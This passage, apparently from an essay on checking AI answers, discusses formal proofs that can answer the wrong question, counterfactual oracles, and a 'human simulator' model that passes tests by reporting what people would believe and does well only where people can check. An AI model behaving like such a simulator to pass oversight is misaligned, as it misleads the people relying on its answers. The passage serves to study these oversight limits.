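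A user who has a formal proof doesn't have to trust the model's account of how it found the answer. But the proof has to answer the intended question. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, two of the model's answers were correct only because the written questions had left out a necessary condition. The researchers had to check the proofs and also compare the formal statements with the original conjectures.

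Some questions, such as what an ideal adviser would recommend, have no outcome to observe and usually no proof to check. A counterfactual oracle cannot help with these, because its trainers would have nothing to score its answers against. A human simulator could pass the remaining tests by giving a consistent account of what people would believe, with reasons that really determine its answers. Testing the model on similar questions with known answers would not rule out a human simulator, because it does well on the questions that people can check.
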